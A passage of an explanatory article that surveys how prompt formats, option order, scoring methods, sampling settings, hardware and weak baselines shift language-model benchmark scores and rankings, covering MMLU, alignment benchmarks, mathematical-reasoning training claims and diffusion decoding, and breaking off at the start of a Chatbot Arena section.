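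## Multiple-choice benchmarks: the same model under 26 configurations

A multiple-choice benchmark fixes the questions, the options and the correct answers, but the evaluator still chooses the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and the method for working out which option the model has picked. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) varied these three choices across 26 configurations, testing the same 12 open-weight models on the same questions. One model scored anywhere from 31 to 89 percent depending on the configuration, and each of four models came first under at least one configuration.

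Researchers had known for several years that such choices affect scores. Parupudi varied these choices together and recorded whether each answer was right, so readers can check how much each choice matters and how much the conclusions depend on the study's own definitions.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its top model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that three programs for running MMLU gave the same model different scores.

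| Program | How it decides whether the model is right | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The correct letter must be more probable than the other three letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM, from Stanford | The correct letter must be the text the model would actually produce | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| EleutherAI harness, early 2023 | The correct answer, letter and text together, must be more probable than the other full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

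The leaderboard used the EleutherAI harness, the only one of the three under which Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B. That harness also raised GPT-NeoX-20B from roughly chance to 33 percent, so it was not simply stricter. The prompts also differed slightly; for example, one program left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options.

The harness's developers later changed their code to match the original, and Hugging Face began recalculating the leaderboard. But Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still listed model developers' use of non-standard prompts among the reasons why published MMLU scores were hard to compare.

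### Formatting, wording and option order

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the prompt's formatting, such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and in the most extreme case LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points.

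Formatting could also reverse a comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. In 76 percent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A significance test under a single format therefore does little to rule out a reversal under another.

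Rewording the instructions has similar effects. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrases. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

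The ranking example is an extreme case, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the two wordings that disagreed most from more than a hundred per task and scored each on only 100 questions. Across all the wordings, the rankings agreed weakly on some groups of tasks and moderately or strongly on others. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers of new models report the average over many wordings. Someone building a product around one fixed prompt can reasonably compare each model's best score instead, but should check that score on new questions, because choosing the best wording is a form of best-of-N selection.

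The order of the options affects scores because some models favour certain positions. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, placed all the correct answers on MMLU in the same position. Llama 2 7B scored 41.8 percent with the original order, 66.4 percent when the correct answer was always A, and 23.4 percent when it was always D. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that shuffling the contents of the options lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, but by different amounts.

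Changes of this kind moved some of the 11 models in Alzahrani and colleagues' ranking by as many as eight places. But not every change to a prompt can reorder a leaderboard. The ranking hardly changed, for example, when the researchers left out the subject's name, wrote "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", or took the worked examples from a different subject.

*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these studies to call the problem "researcher degrees of freedom". It compared five ways of extracting a model's answer to questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. Comparing the probabilities of the option labels worked best for three of the four models, but reading the generated text worked slightly better for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned that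 such freedom can lead researchers to overstate their results even without intending to mislead, and suggested preregistration as one remedy.

### The grid of 26 configurations

Parupudi used 3,679 questions: 1,000 each from MMLU, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), and 679 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the software always took the most probable next token rather than sampling at random.

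Twenty-four of the configurations combined four prompt formats with six option orders. In these, the model wrote an answer and the software searched the text for a label. The other two used likelihood scoring with slightly different prompts. Parupudi compares all other results with the leaderboard from the reference configuration, which used letters followed by periods, the original option order and written answers.

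| Type of configuration | Number | Winner | Winner's accuracy | Lead over second place, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with periods | 6 | gemma4-31b | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | gemma4-31b | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
| Letters, with an instruction to choose carefully | 6 | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
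| Likelihood scoring | 2 | llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, one each | 60.5–61.0% | 1 and 3 |

Two of the four first places thus rest on leads of one and three questions out of 3,679, which are effectively ties. Parupudi reports these margins and uses the other 24 configurations to support the claim that the harness determines the winner. Without TruthfulQA, the number of winners falls to three. Still, mixtral-8x7b, which came 11th of 12 in the reference configuration, competed for first place under likelihood scoring.

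Parupudi then classified each question separately for each model. A question is robust if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and config-fragile otherwise. On average, 85 percent of a model's correct answers in the reference configuration became wrong in at least one other configuration.

Parupudi's most far-reaching claim is that the stable answers do not support the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The 12 models form 11 adjacent pairs, ten of which differ in score. Fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7 percent of each gap. On questions that were robust for both models, five of the 11 pairs gave identical results, four differed on a single question, and in the other two the differences cancelled out.

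### The range without likelihood scoring

Google's gemma4-31b had the widest range, from 30.6 to 88.6 percent. The lowest score almost certainly comes from likelihood scoring, where the model fell to ninth and tenth place. A reader who rejects likelihood scoring for chat models would therefore need the range across the other 24 configurations.

Judging by the published margins, at least 36 of the 58 points remain when likelihood scoring is left out. The best score of gemma4-31b with letter labels was 88.6 percent. In one of the configurations with digit labels, it scored at most 52.5, because qwen3-14b won with 60.1 and llama3.3-70b came second with 52.5. Leaving out likelihood scoring reduces the number of winners from four to two, but the choice between letters and digits still decides which of those two comes first.

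Some of the 36-point drop with digits may reflect how the model phrased its answers rather than whether it knew them. The software let each model write at most eight tokens, then searched for a standalone letter from A to D or a standalone digit from 1 to 4. If it found none, it marked the answer wrong. A model that began by explaining its reasoning, or that wrote out the correct option without its label, got no credit. The software also converted the text to capitals before searching for letters, so it would have counted the article "a" as option A. The released data include a count of unreadable answers, but the paper's analysis does not separate them from wrong ones.

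The best scores in Parupudi's results support this reading. Ranking the models by their best configurations gives nearly the same order as the reference leaderboard, with only 3 of the 66 pairs changing places. The best of 26 scores includes a little luck, but the comparison suggests that the models differ less in how well they do with a suitable prompt than in how much an unsuitable one lowers their scores. The reference ranking is a reasonable guide for someone who can choose a prompt for each model, but it could badly mislead someone who must use the same digit-labelled form with every model.

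The order of the options, by contrast, hardly affected gemma4-31b's total score. With letters and periods as labels, its accuracy stayed within 1.3 points across all six orders. But the model answered only 80 percent of the questions correctly in every order, compared with about 88 percent in any single one. Between orders, about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the total score did not reflect these changes.

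### Likelihood scoring and chat models

Likelihood scoring always yields an answer, needs no rules for extracting one from generated text, and works for models not yet trained to follow instructions. It is also the default in widely used evaluation software, which is why Parupudi considers it defensible.

However, people who use a chat model see only the text it writes. Developers train chat models to respond in a certain style, perhaps in full sentences, so a bare answer may be improbable even when the model would give the same answer in a sentence. Probability also depends on how common a phrase is, and may be split among several phrasings of the same answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that further training to make models helpful can make their probabilities a less reliable guide to their answers.

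Parupudi's version has a further problem, because the prompt contains only the question and not the answer options. The software measures how probable each option is as a continuation, averaged over the option's tokens. This works poorly for questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which make little sense without the list. Alzahrani and colleagues call this method cloze scoring and point out that it isn't a true multiple-choice test. They recommend a hybrid that includes all the options in the prompt and then compares the probabilities of their texts.

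This also complicates Parupudi's ranking of the three choices by importance. The models averaged 75 percent in the reference configuration. On average, they got 60 percent of the questions right under all six option orders, 40 percent under all four formats, and 31 percent under both written answers and likelihood scoring. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most. But what the model was shown changed along with the scoring method, so the grid cannot show which change lowered the scores.

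Likelihood scoring with hidden options is therefore a weak test of how well a chat model answers multiple-choice questions. It can still help researchers study what a model has learned before its final training, or compare versions of one model during development. A reader choosing a chatbot has good reason to ignore those two configurations.

The strongest evidence that scoring methods exaggerate the problem comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The first was each benchmark's conventional method, which for multiple choice meant likelihood scoring. The second was an LLM judge that read the model's written answer and decided whether it meant the same as the correct one.

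On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompts under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

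Gemma models showed the widest swings in both studies, which suggests that likelihood scoring works particularly badly for this family. But Hua and colleagues' comparison does not show how much the judge itself contributed, because it switched both from probabilities to written text and from strict rules to lenient ones. On a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Interpreting the answers carefully may therefore matter more than using a language model to do it.

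Some sensitivity remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade answers to 300 questions, 50 from each of six benchmarks. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 prompts, so more than a quarter would count as config-fragile even with human graders. The average scores, however, barely moved.

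Results on longer answers point to an intermediate view. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on summarising legal documents with three different prompts. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14 percent of the gap between the best and worst models. Some models in the middle of the ranking moved by up to seven places because their scores were close, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart.

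### How the definition of "robust" affects the result

A question counts as robust only if the result is the same under all 26 configurations, so adding a configuration can reduce the number of robust questions but never increase it. If a model had an independent 98 percent chance of being right under each configuration, it would be right under all 26 only 59 percent of the time. Results under real configurations are correlated, so the chance of being right under all of them falls more slowly as configurations are added.

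A single unsuitable configuration can also largely determine the result. In its worst configuration, gemma4-31b scored 30.6 percent, so it answered at most 30.6 percent of the questions correctly in all 26. That configuration alone makes at least 65 percent of the model's correct reference answers fragile. Parupudi reports that 96 percent are fragile.

The definition weakens the claim about neighbouring models in particular. Two models can differ on a question that is robust for both only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge will seldom be wrong that consistently. If it picks at random, or always picks the first option, it will sometimes land on the correct answer as the software shuffles the list. So when one model has the knowledge and its neighbour picks at random, the question is fragile for the neighbour.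 The difference then counts towards the fragile share of the gap, even though it reflects a real difference in knowledge.

The 95.7 percent figure is also less surprising than it looks, because very few questions were robust for both models in a pair. The ten pairs with a gap averaged 154 such questions, or 4.2 percent of the total. If every gap had been spread evenly over all 3,679 questions, the fragile ones would have accounted for 95.8 percent of it on average. Pooling the questions from all the pairs raises the observed share to 99.7 percent, so the robust questions do contribute less than their number would suggest. But this is expected if a lack of knowledge mostly shows up as inconsistent answers.

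Parupudi considers the objection that fragile questions may simply be hard ones. One reply is that questions a model always gets wrong count as robust. Another is that fragility has a correlation of 0.28 with discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. Neither reply rules out guessing as the explanation, because a question that strong models reliably answer correctly and weak models guess at will be both discriminating and fragile.

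The correlation still matters in practice because some evaluators save money by shortening a benchmark to the questions that discriminate best. Among the 100 most discriminating questions in Parupudi's data, a question was fragile for 96 percent of models on average, compared with 85 percent in the whole set. The whole set produced four different winners across the 26 configurations, random subsets of 100 questions produced about 5.1, and the 100 most discriminating questions produced about 5.7. Most of the increase therefore came from having fewer questions rather than from how Parupudi selected them.

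Counting reversals gives better evidence about the rankings, because it doesn't depend on the definition of "robust". The models gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b, three questions apart in the reference configuration, swapped order in 21 of the 26 configurations. But llama3.2-3b never outscored mixtral-8x7b, and qwen3-4b outscored qwen3-32b only once. So some neighbours are effectively tied, while others keep their order under nearly every choice. These counts still depend on which configurations are in the grid. The six option orders often give similar results, so the 26 configurations contain far fewer than 26 independent tests.

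### Rankings on alignment benchmarks

The same choices affect claims about safety. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks related to alignment: TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and XSTest (refusal of harmless requests).

They varied four prompt templates, three sampling settings, three numbers of worked examples and two scoring methods. Only some combinations were valid, and these produced 612 scores. For each pair of models, the rank-flip rate is the share of configurations in which the two models' order is the reverse of their more common order. It is 0 if one model never beats the other, and cannot exceed 50 percent. The table gives the highest rate among the three pairs and how many of the six possible orders of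 the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest rank-flip rate | Orders found | Highest rate, written answers only | Orders found, written answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 | 36.1% | 4 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 | 25.0% | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 | 36.1% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 | 36.1% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 | – | – |

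On XSTest, an evaluator could therefore obtain any of the six possible rankings of the three models, or five of the six if the most random sampling setting was excluded. On TruthfulQA, the 12 configurations with likelihood scoring all gave the same order, and part of the instability came from mixing the two scoring methods. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the rankings were just as unstable with written answers alone.

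An important weakness of the rank-flip rate is that it counts every lead equally, however small. Each benchmark had only 292 or 295 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If two models were equally good, small random differences could push the rate towards its maximum. Li and colleagues checked four configurations on three random subsets of TruthfulQA and found that each configuration ranked the models in the same order every time. But the subsets overlapped heavily, since each contained 80 percent of the questions, and the check did not cover the other benchmarks. The results show that an evaluator can change which of these models scores higher, but not how often the difference would be large enough to matter.

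The same researchers ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three common evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, far more than chance would explain with 300 questions per package. As with MMLU in 2023, the packages scored different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, one compared the probabilities of the full answers and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Standard protocols such as OLMES try to prevent this by fixing these details in advance.

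## Mathematical reasoning: reported gains measured again

Many papers about language models report how much further training improved an existing model's benchmark scores. The gain can look too large because the score after training was lucky or because the score before training was measured too low. Critics found both problems in research on mathematical reasoning in 2025.

In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Many groups then tried to get similar results from small open models. Most used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, often written by a larger model.

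Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many of these models under common conditions. They concluded that most of the reinforcement learning methods brought only modest improvements, far smaller than originally claimed. Much of their evidence comes from AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. They also used AMC'23, with 40 competition problems, and MATH500, with 500.

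### Thirty problems and one run

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. For a model with 30 percent accuracy, the standard error of a single run is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 8.4 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 14 to 46 percent.

This standard error covers both prediction noise and data noise, and a new seed redraws only the prediction noise. If p_i is the model's chance of solving problem i, the standard deviation between runs on n problems is

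√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / n

If a model averages 30 percent on AIME'24, the standard deviation of its score between runs could be anywhere from zero, if it always solved the same nine problems and never the other 21, to 8.4 points, if it had a 30 percent chance on every problem. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On 30 independently answered problems, however, the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, its value at 50 percent accuracy. The 15 points are more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Elsewhere they report standard deviations of 3.6 to 5.2 points for individual models on AIME'24. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, picking the best of ten runs would add nearly 8 points by luck.

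Averaging over seeds reduces this noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the standard error is 2.2 points for an average of five runs and 0.9 points for an average of 30. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 seeds for tests this small. But more seeds cannot make up for having only 30 problems. In the example with 30 percent accuracy, an estimate of how the model does on similar problems would still have an uncertainty of about 6.7 points, however many seeds were used.

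The original papers had used very different set-ups for AIME'24:

| Model | Training | Software | Temperature | Token limit | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Supervised | Not stated | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement | verl | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | Reinforcement | LightEval | 0.6 | 32,768 | 32 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | Reinforcement | Own code | 0.6 | 32,768 | 5 |
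| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | Reinforcement | verl | 1.0 | 16,000 | 32 |
| LIMR (7B) | Reinforcement | Own code | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement | Own code | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

### Temperature, token limits and hardware

Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p moved it by up to 8 points. Top-p restricts the random draw to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen level. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but less stable ones. Token limits also affected accuracy, because a model that runs out of space before stating its answer gets no credit.

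Hardware also appeared to affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME'24 accuracy differed by up to 8 points for one OpenRS model and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. They then tried to remove the differences, but with identical software on the same type of GPU, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still scored 7.3 percent on their own cluster and 11.3 percent on a rented one. Another model scored 53.0 percent on one type of GPU and 57.1 percent on a newer type, even after they forced the software to use repeatable calculations. A third model scored between 19.3 and 23.0 percent in consecutive evaluations on one cluster.

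The settings may not account for all of this variation, because most of these scores are averages over ten seeds and still contain noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the highest and lowest of 11 such averages will typically differ by about 5 points even when the setting has no effect, and the highest and lowest of five by nearly 4. The effect of temperature is clearly larger than these differences. The 8-point effects of top-p and hardware are less convincing, since each is the largest found among several models.

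Changing the hardware may act mainly like changing the random seed. GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and a rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer. A different GPU would then produce new random draws without making the model better or worse on average. If this explanation is right, averaging over more runs would reduce the hardware noise, which Hochlehnert and colleagues call irreducible.

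They advise tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and comparing the models at their best settings. As with choosing the best prompt wording, this becomes best-of-N selection if researchers tune on the test problems. With ten seeds at each of 11 equally good temperatures, the best average would be about 2.5 points too high. A fair comparison therefore also requires separate tuning problems, or at least the same number of tries for every model.

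### What remained of the claimed gains

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues used one software package and one type of rented GPU. They ran ten seeds for the small tests and three for the larger ones, fewer than the 30 they recommend, citing cost. All four of the 1.5-billion-parameter models they highlight scored lower on AIME'24 than their developers had reported.

| Model | Reported | Measured again | Difference |
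|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 29.7% | −17.0 |
| FastCuRL-1.5B | 43.1% | 36.3% | −6.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 37.0% | −6.1 |
| II-Thought-1.5B | 34.2% | 32.0% | −2.2 |

A lower score does not mean the training failed, because the starting model may also score differently under the new conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with its starting model. They averaged the results on each problem over the seeds and tested whether the trained model did better across problems, with a significance threshold of .01.

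When measured again, DeepScaleR and FastCuRL still improved significantly on many benchmarks, although their scores were 6 to 7 points lower than reported. OpenRS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, showed no significant improvement, and neither did STILL-3. II-Thought improved modestly, mostly on AIME'24. All of these models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from the full R1's solutions. A newer model, Nemotron-RR, improved on that starting model more reliably.

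Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from base models. Oat-Zero, LIMR and SimpleRL-Zoo, all built on Qwen2.5 base models, made significant gains, especially on MATH500 and two other large benchmarks. However, Qwen's developers had achieved roughly the same improvement with ordinary instruction tuning. Among the reinforcement learning models, only Open-Reasoner-Zero was competitive with the instruction-tuned ones.

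One figure in the paper shows that the improvements from recent methods fall within the range of scores that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B gets under different seeds and sampling settings. The paper concludes from this, in the caption, that the methods do not significantly beat that model. But a method's average over many runs can be reliably higher than the model's average even if it lies within the range of the model's single runs. In the paper's own tests, the gains from DeepScaleR and FastCuRL were significant.

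A model can improve and still show no significant gain on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. If training changes the success rate by different amounts on different problems, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gain has a standard error of about 3.7 points and must reach about 9 points to be significant at the .01 level. This test would usually miss a real improvement of 5 points, although the larger benchmarks could detect it.

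Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. Models such as OpenThinker and s1.1 consistently beat the instruction-tuned models they started from, and their gains carried over to AIME'25, the next year's competition. But the comparison between training methods is unequal, because the supervised models learned from solutions written by much larger models, while the reinforcement learning models had only a signal that an answer was right or wrong. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train R1, the model that wrote many of those solutions.

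The gains from reinforcement learning on AIME'24 mostly did not carry over to AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, with developers having adapted their methods to a familiar test. Chance could explain the result for any single model, since each set has only 30 problems. Under the same assumption as before, the difference between a model's gains on the two sets has a standard error of about 5 points. The pattern across several models is stronger evidence, but weaker than their number suggests, because they all took the same two tests. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues raise a related doubt about such benchmarks, based on their finding that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training problems gave nearly the same score as training on the test problems themselves.

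### Baselines that scored too low

A "before" score that is too low inflates the reported gain, even when luck hasn't raised the "after" score. In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official figure or with the measurements in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the seven, the starting score was well below the reference. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

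One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH500 even when training rewarded its answers at random. Rewarding correct answers improved it by 28.8 points. The paper put the untrained model's score at about 49 percent, while the reference score was 64.3 percent. Measured from the reference score, the gain is about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with rewards for correct answers.

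This calculation assumes that a better evaluation would raise only the "before" score. If it raised the "after" score by 15 points as well, the original gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues did not re-run any of the models, so they could not settle the question. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe the essay as an attempted replication that failed to find the improvements. This overstates what the essay did, which was to show that the papers had not established the size of their gains. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs so that the gains can be checked properly.

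In another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that training on a single problem roughly doubled a small model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks. In an appendix, they tested more directly how much of this gain came from correcting the format of the answers. They trained one version by rewarding it whenever the software could read its answer, right or wrong. They also put the single problem into the prompt as a worked example, without any training.

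| What the researchers did | 1.5B model, MATH500 | 1.5B model, average of six | 7B model, MATH500 | 7B model, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.0% | 17.6% | 51.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen's four standard examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 18.0% | 59.2% | 21.7% |
| The single problem as an example in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% | 75.4% | 37.4% |
| Training that rewards any readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% | – | – |
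| Training on the single problem, rewarding correct answers | 72.8% | 35.0% | 79.2% | 40.2% |

A better prompt alone raised the 7B model's average score by 15.0 points, compared with 17.8 points from training. For the 1.5B model, the prompt produced less than half of the gain from training, and training for readable answers produced two thirds. The remaining 5.8 points depended on rewarding correct answers, and Wang and colleagues take them as evidence of better reasoning. However, the prompt used an example that they had found by first training the 1.5B model on 1,209 problems, and Qwen's standard examples hardly changed either model's average. They also reported the version of each trained model that scored best on the six test benchmarks, which slightly favours the trained models.

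Under the original prompt, the untrained 1.5B model scored low on MATH500 because it produced fewer correct answers, not because the software failed to read correct ones. An LLM judge that graded the outputs without regard to format put the accuracy at 35.8 percent, almost the same as the software's 36.0.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reaches a similar result by changing the prompt in another way. Chat models receive questions inside a template, fixed text that marks who is speaking, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not learned to work with one. The paper reports that most of the model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it already had without the template. The model may also have seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent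 of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark of problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains. But other researchers have found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, so *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question.

Answers that scoring software fails to read matter more when researchers test whether mathematical training also helps in other subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models that had learned in training to put the final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical notation that evaluation software often looks for. On 500 school science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with software that read only boxed answers. On the same outputs, it was 9.8 points with Lyu's own software, which also accepted answers stated in plain text. Scoring with two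 other programs gave a gain of 1.0 point and a loss of 1.8 points.

Across four pairs of 7B models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points when existing software extracted the answers to 4.0 when Lyu's software did. Format therefore accounted for 82 percent of that 22.5-point gain, or 77 percent when language models extracted the answers instead. These percentages apply to Lyu's prompts and choice of software, not to the gains that the models' developers published. On MATH500 and the school problems of GSM8K, models boxed nearly all their readable answers both before and after training, and almost none of the gain came from format when software extracted only boxed answers.

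### Unequal tuning in earlier research

Researchers had found weak baselines in language modelling well before the current interest in reasoning. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) re-tested several designs for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Researchers had repeatedly reported that newer designs achieved record results against the LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s. When Melis and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the training settings of each design, the LSTM beat the newer designs and set new records on two benchmarks. The earlier comparisons had partly reflected how much effort researchers had spent tuning each model.

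Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed a way to report that effort in *Show Your Work* (2019). A researcher who has tried many combinations of training settings can use their scores to estimate the best result to expect from one try, five, fifty and so on, and publish the whole curve. Readers can then compare two models at the same tuning budget. The estimate relies on the same principle as the expected gain from picking the best of k variants. Dodge and colleagues found several published comparisons whose conclusion would have changed with a larger or smaller budget.

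Other fields have the same problem. Stoltz and colleagues cite a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers made the standard methods look weaker than they were.

### Decoding methods for diffusion models

A June 2026 study found similar problems in comparisons between ways of running a single model. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. The basic decoding method fills one blank at a time. Faster methods fill several at once, but the new tokens may not fit together. Developers of these methods have often reported large speed gains with no loss of accuracy.

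Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, compared the basic method with six faster ones on two versions of the LLaDA model. On GSM8K they used six prompt templates. The average rank correlation between templates was 0.54 for one version and 0.50 for the other, so about a quarter of the pairs of methods changed order from one template to another.

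Many of these reversals were small. One fast method, Elastic-Cache, beat the basic method by 0.46 points (about six of 1,319 questions) under one template and lost by 0.76 points (about ten questions) under another. But the wording of the prompt could affect accuracy far more than the choice of method. With the same fast method, accuracy was 78.5 percent under one prompt and 67.9 percent under another that meant the same thing.

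The number of worked examples in the prompt could also change which method did better. All six fast methods did worse than the basic one with two examples, but four of them did better than it with four examples. A developer who tested only with four examples could truthfully report that a faster method was also more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fast methods consistently lose accuracy. The evidence is good for some of them, such as dKV-Cache-Decode, which trailed by 3.7 points on average on the first version of LLaDA. AdaBlock-dLLM trailed by only 0.08 points on the same model, which is effectively a tie. Their hardware results support the explanation that scores change between GPUs because of rounding. When they switched to more precise arithmetic, two GPU types that had given different scores gave nearly identical ones.

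### Results for 32-billion-parameter models

Most of the re-tested reasoning models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the few results for larger ones are mixed. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, substantially improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which then scored well above Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Another project, INTELLECT-2, did not meaningfully improve QwQ-32B, but that model was already among the strongest open models of its size.

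Lyu also tested the DAPO model and found that format explained only 2.1 percent of its gain on multiple-choice questions, with an error range of −18.5 to 19.9 percent. The untrained 32B model already boxed its answers when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting. The test covered only one pair of models, so it cannot separate the effects of size, training method and starting model.

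None of these studies tested reinforcement learning in the frontier models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which use far more computing power and unpublished methods. The corrections apply to particular small models and papers from 2025, and do not measure how much reinforcement learning contributes to the strongest systems' mathematical ability.

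## Chatbot Arena: private variants and the best score published

Critics could check the mathematics results because anyone can download the models and rerun the tests. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors to its website, and outsiders cannot repeat that evaluation because only the operators can put a model in front of those voters. Before a model's release, the operators share its results only with its developer.

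In 2025, researchers reported that a few companies had used these private tests to try many versions of a model before publishing one version's score. The operators replied that any company could run such tests and that the effect on ratings was small. Much of the dispute is about whether the published version got its score by luck or because voters really preferred it.

### From votes to ratings

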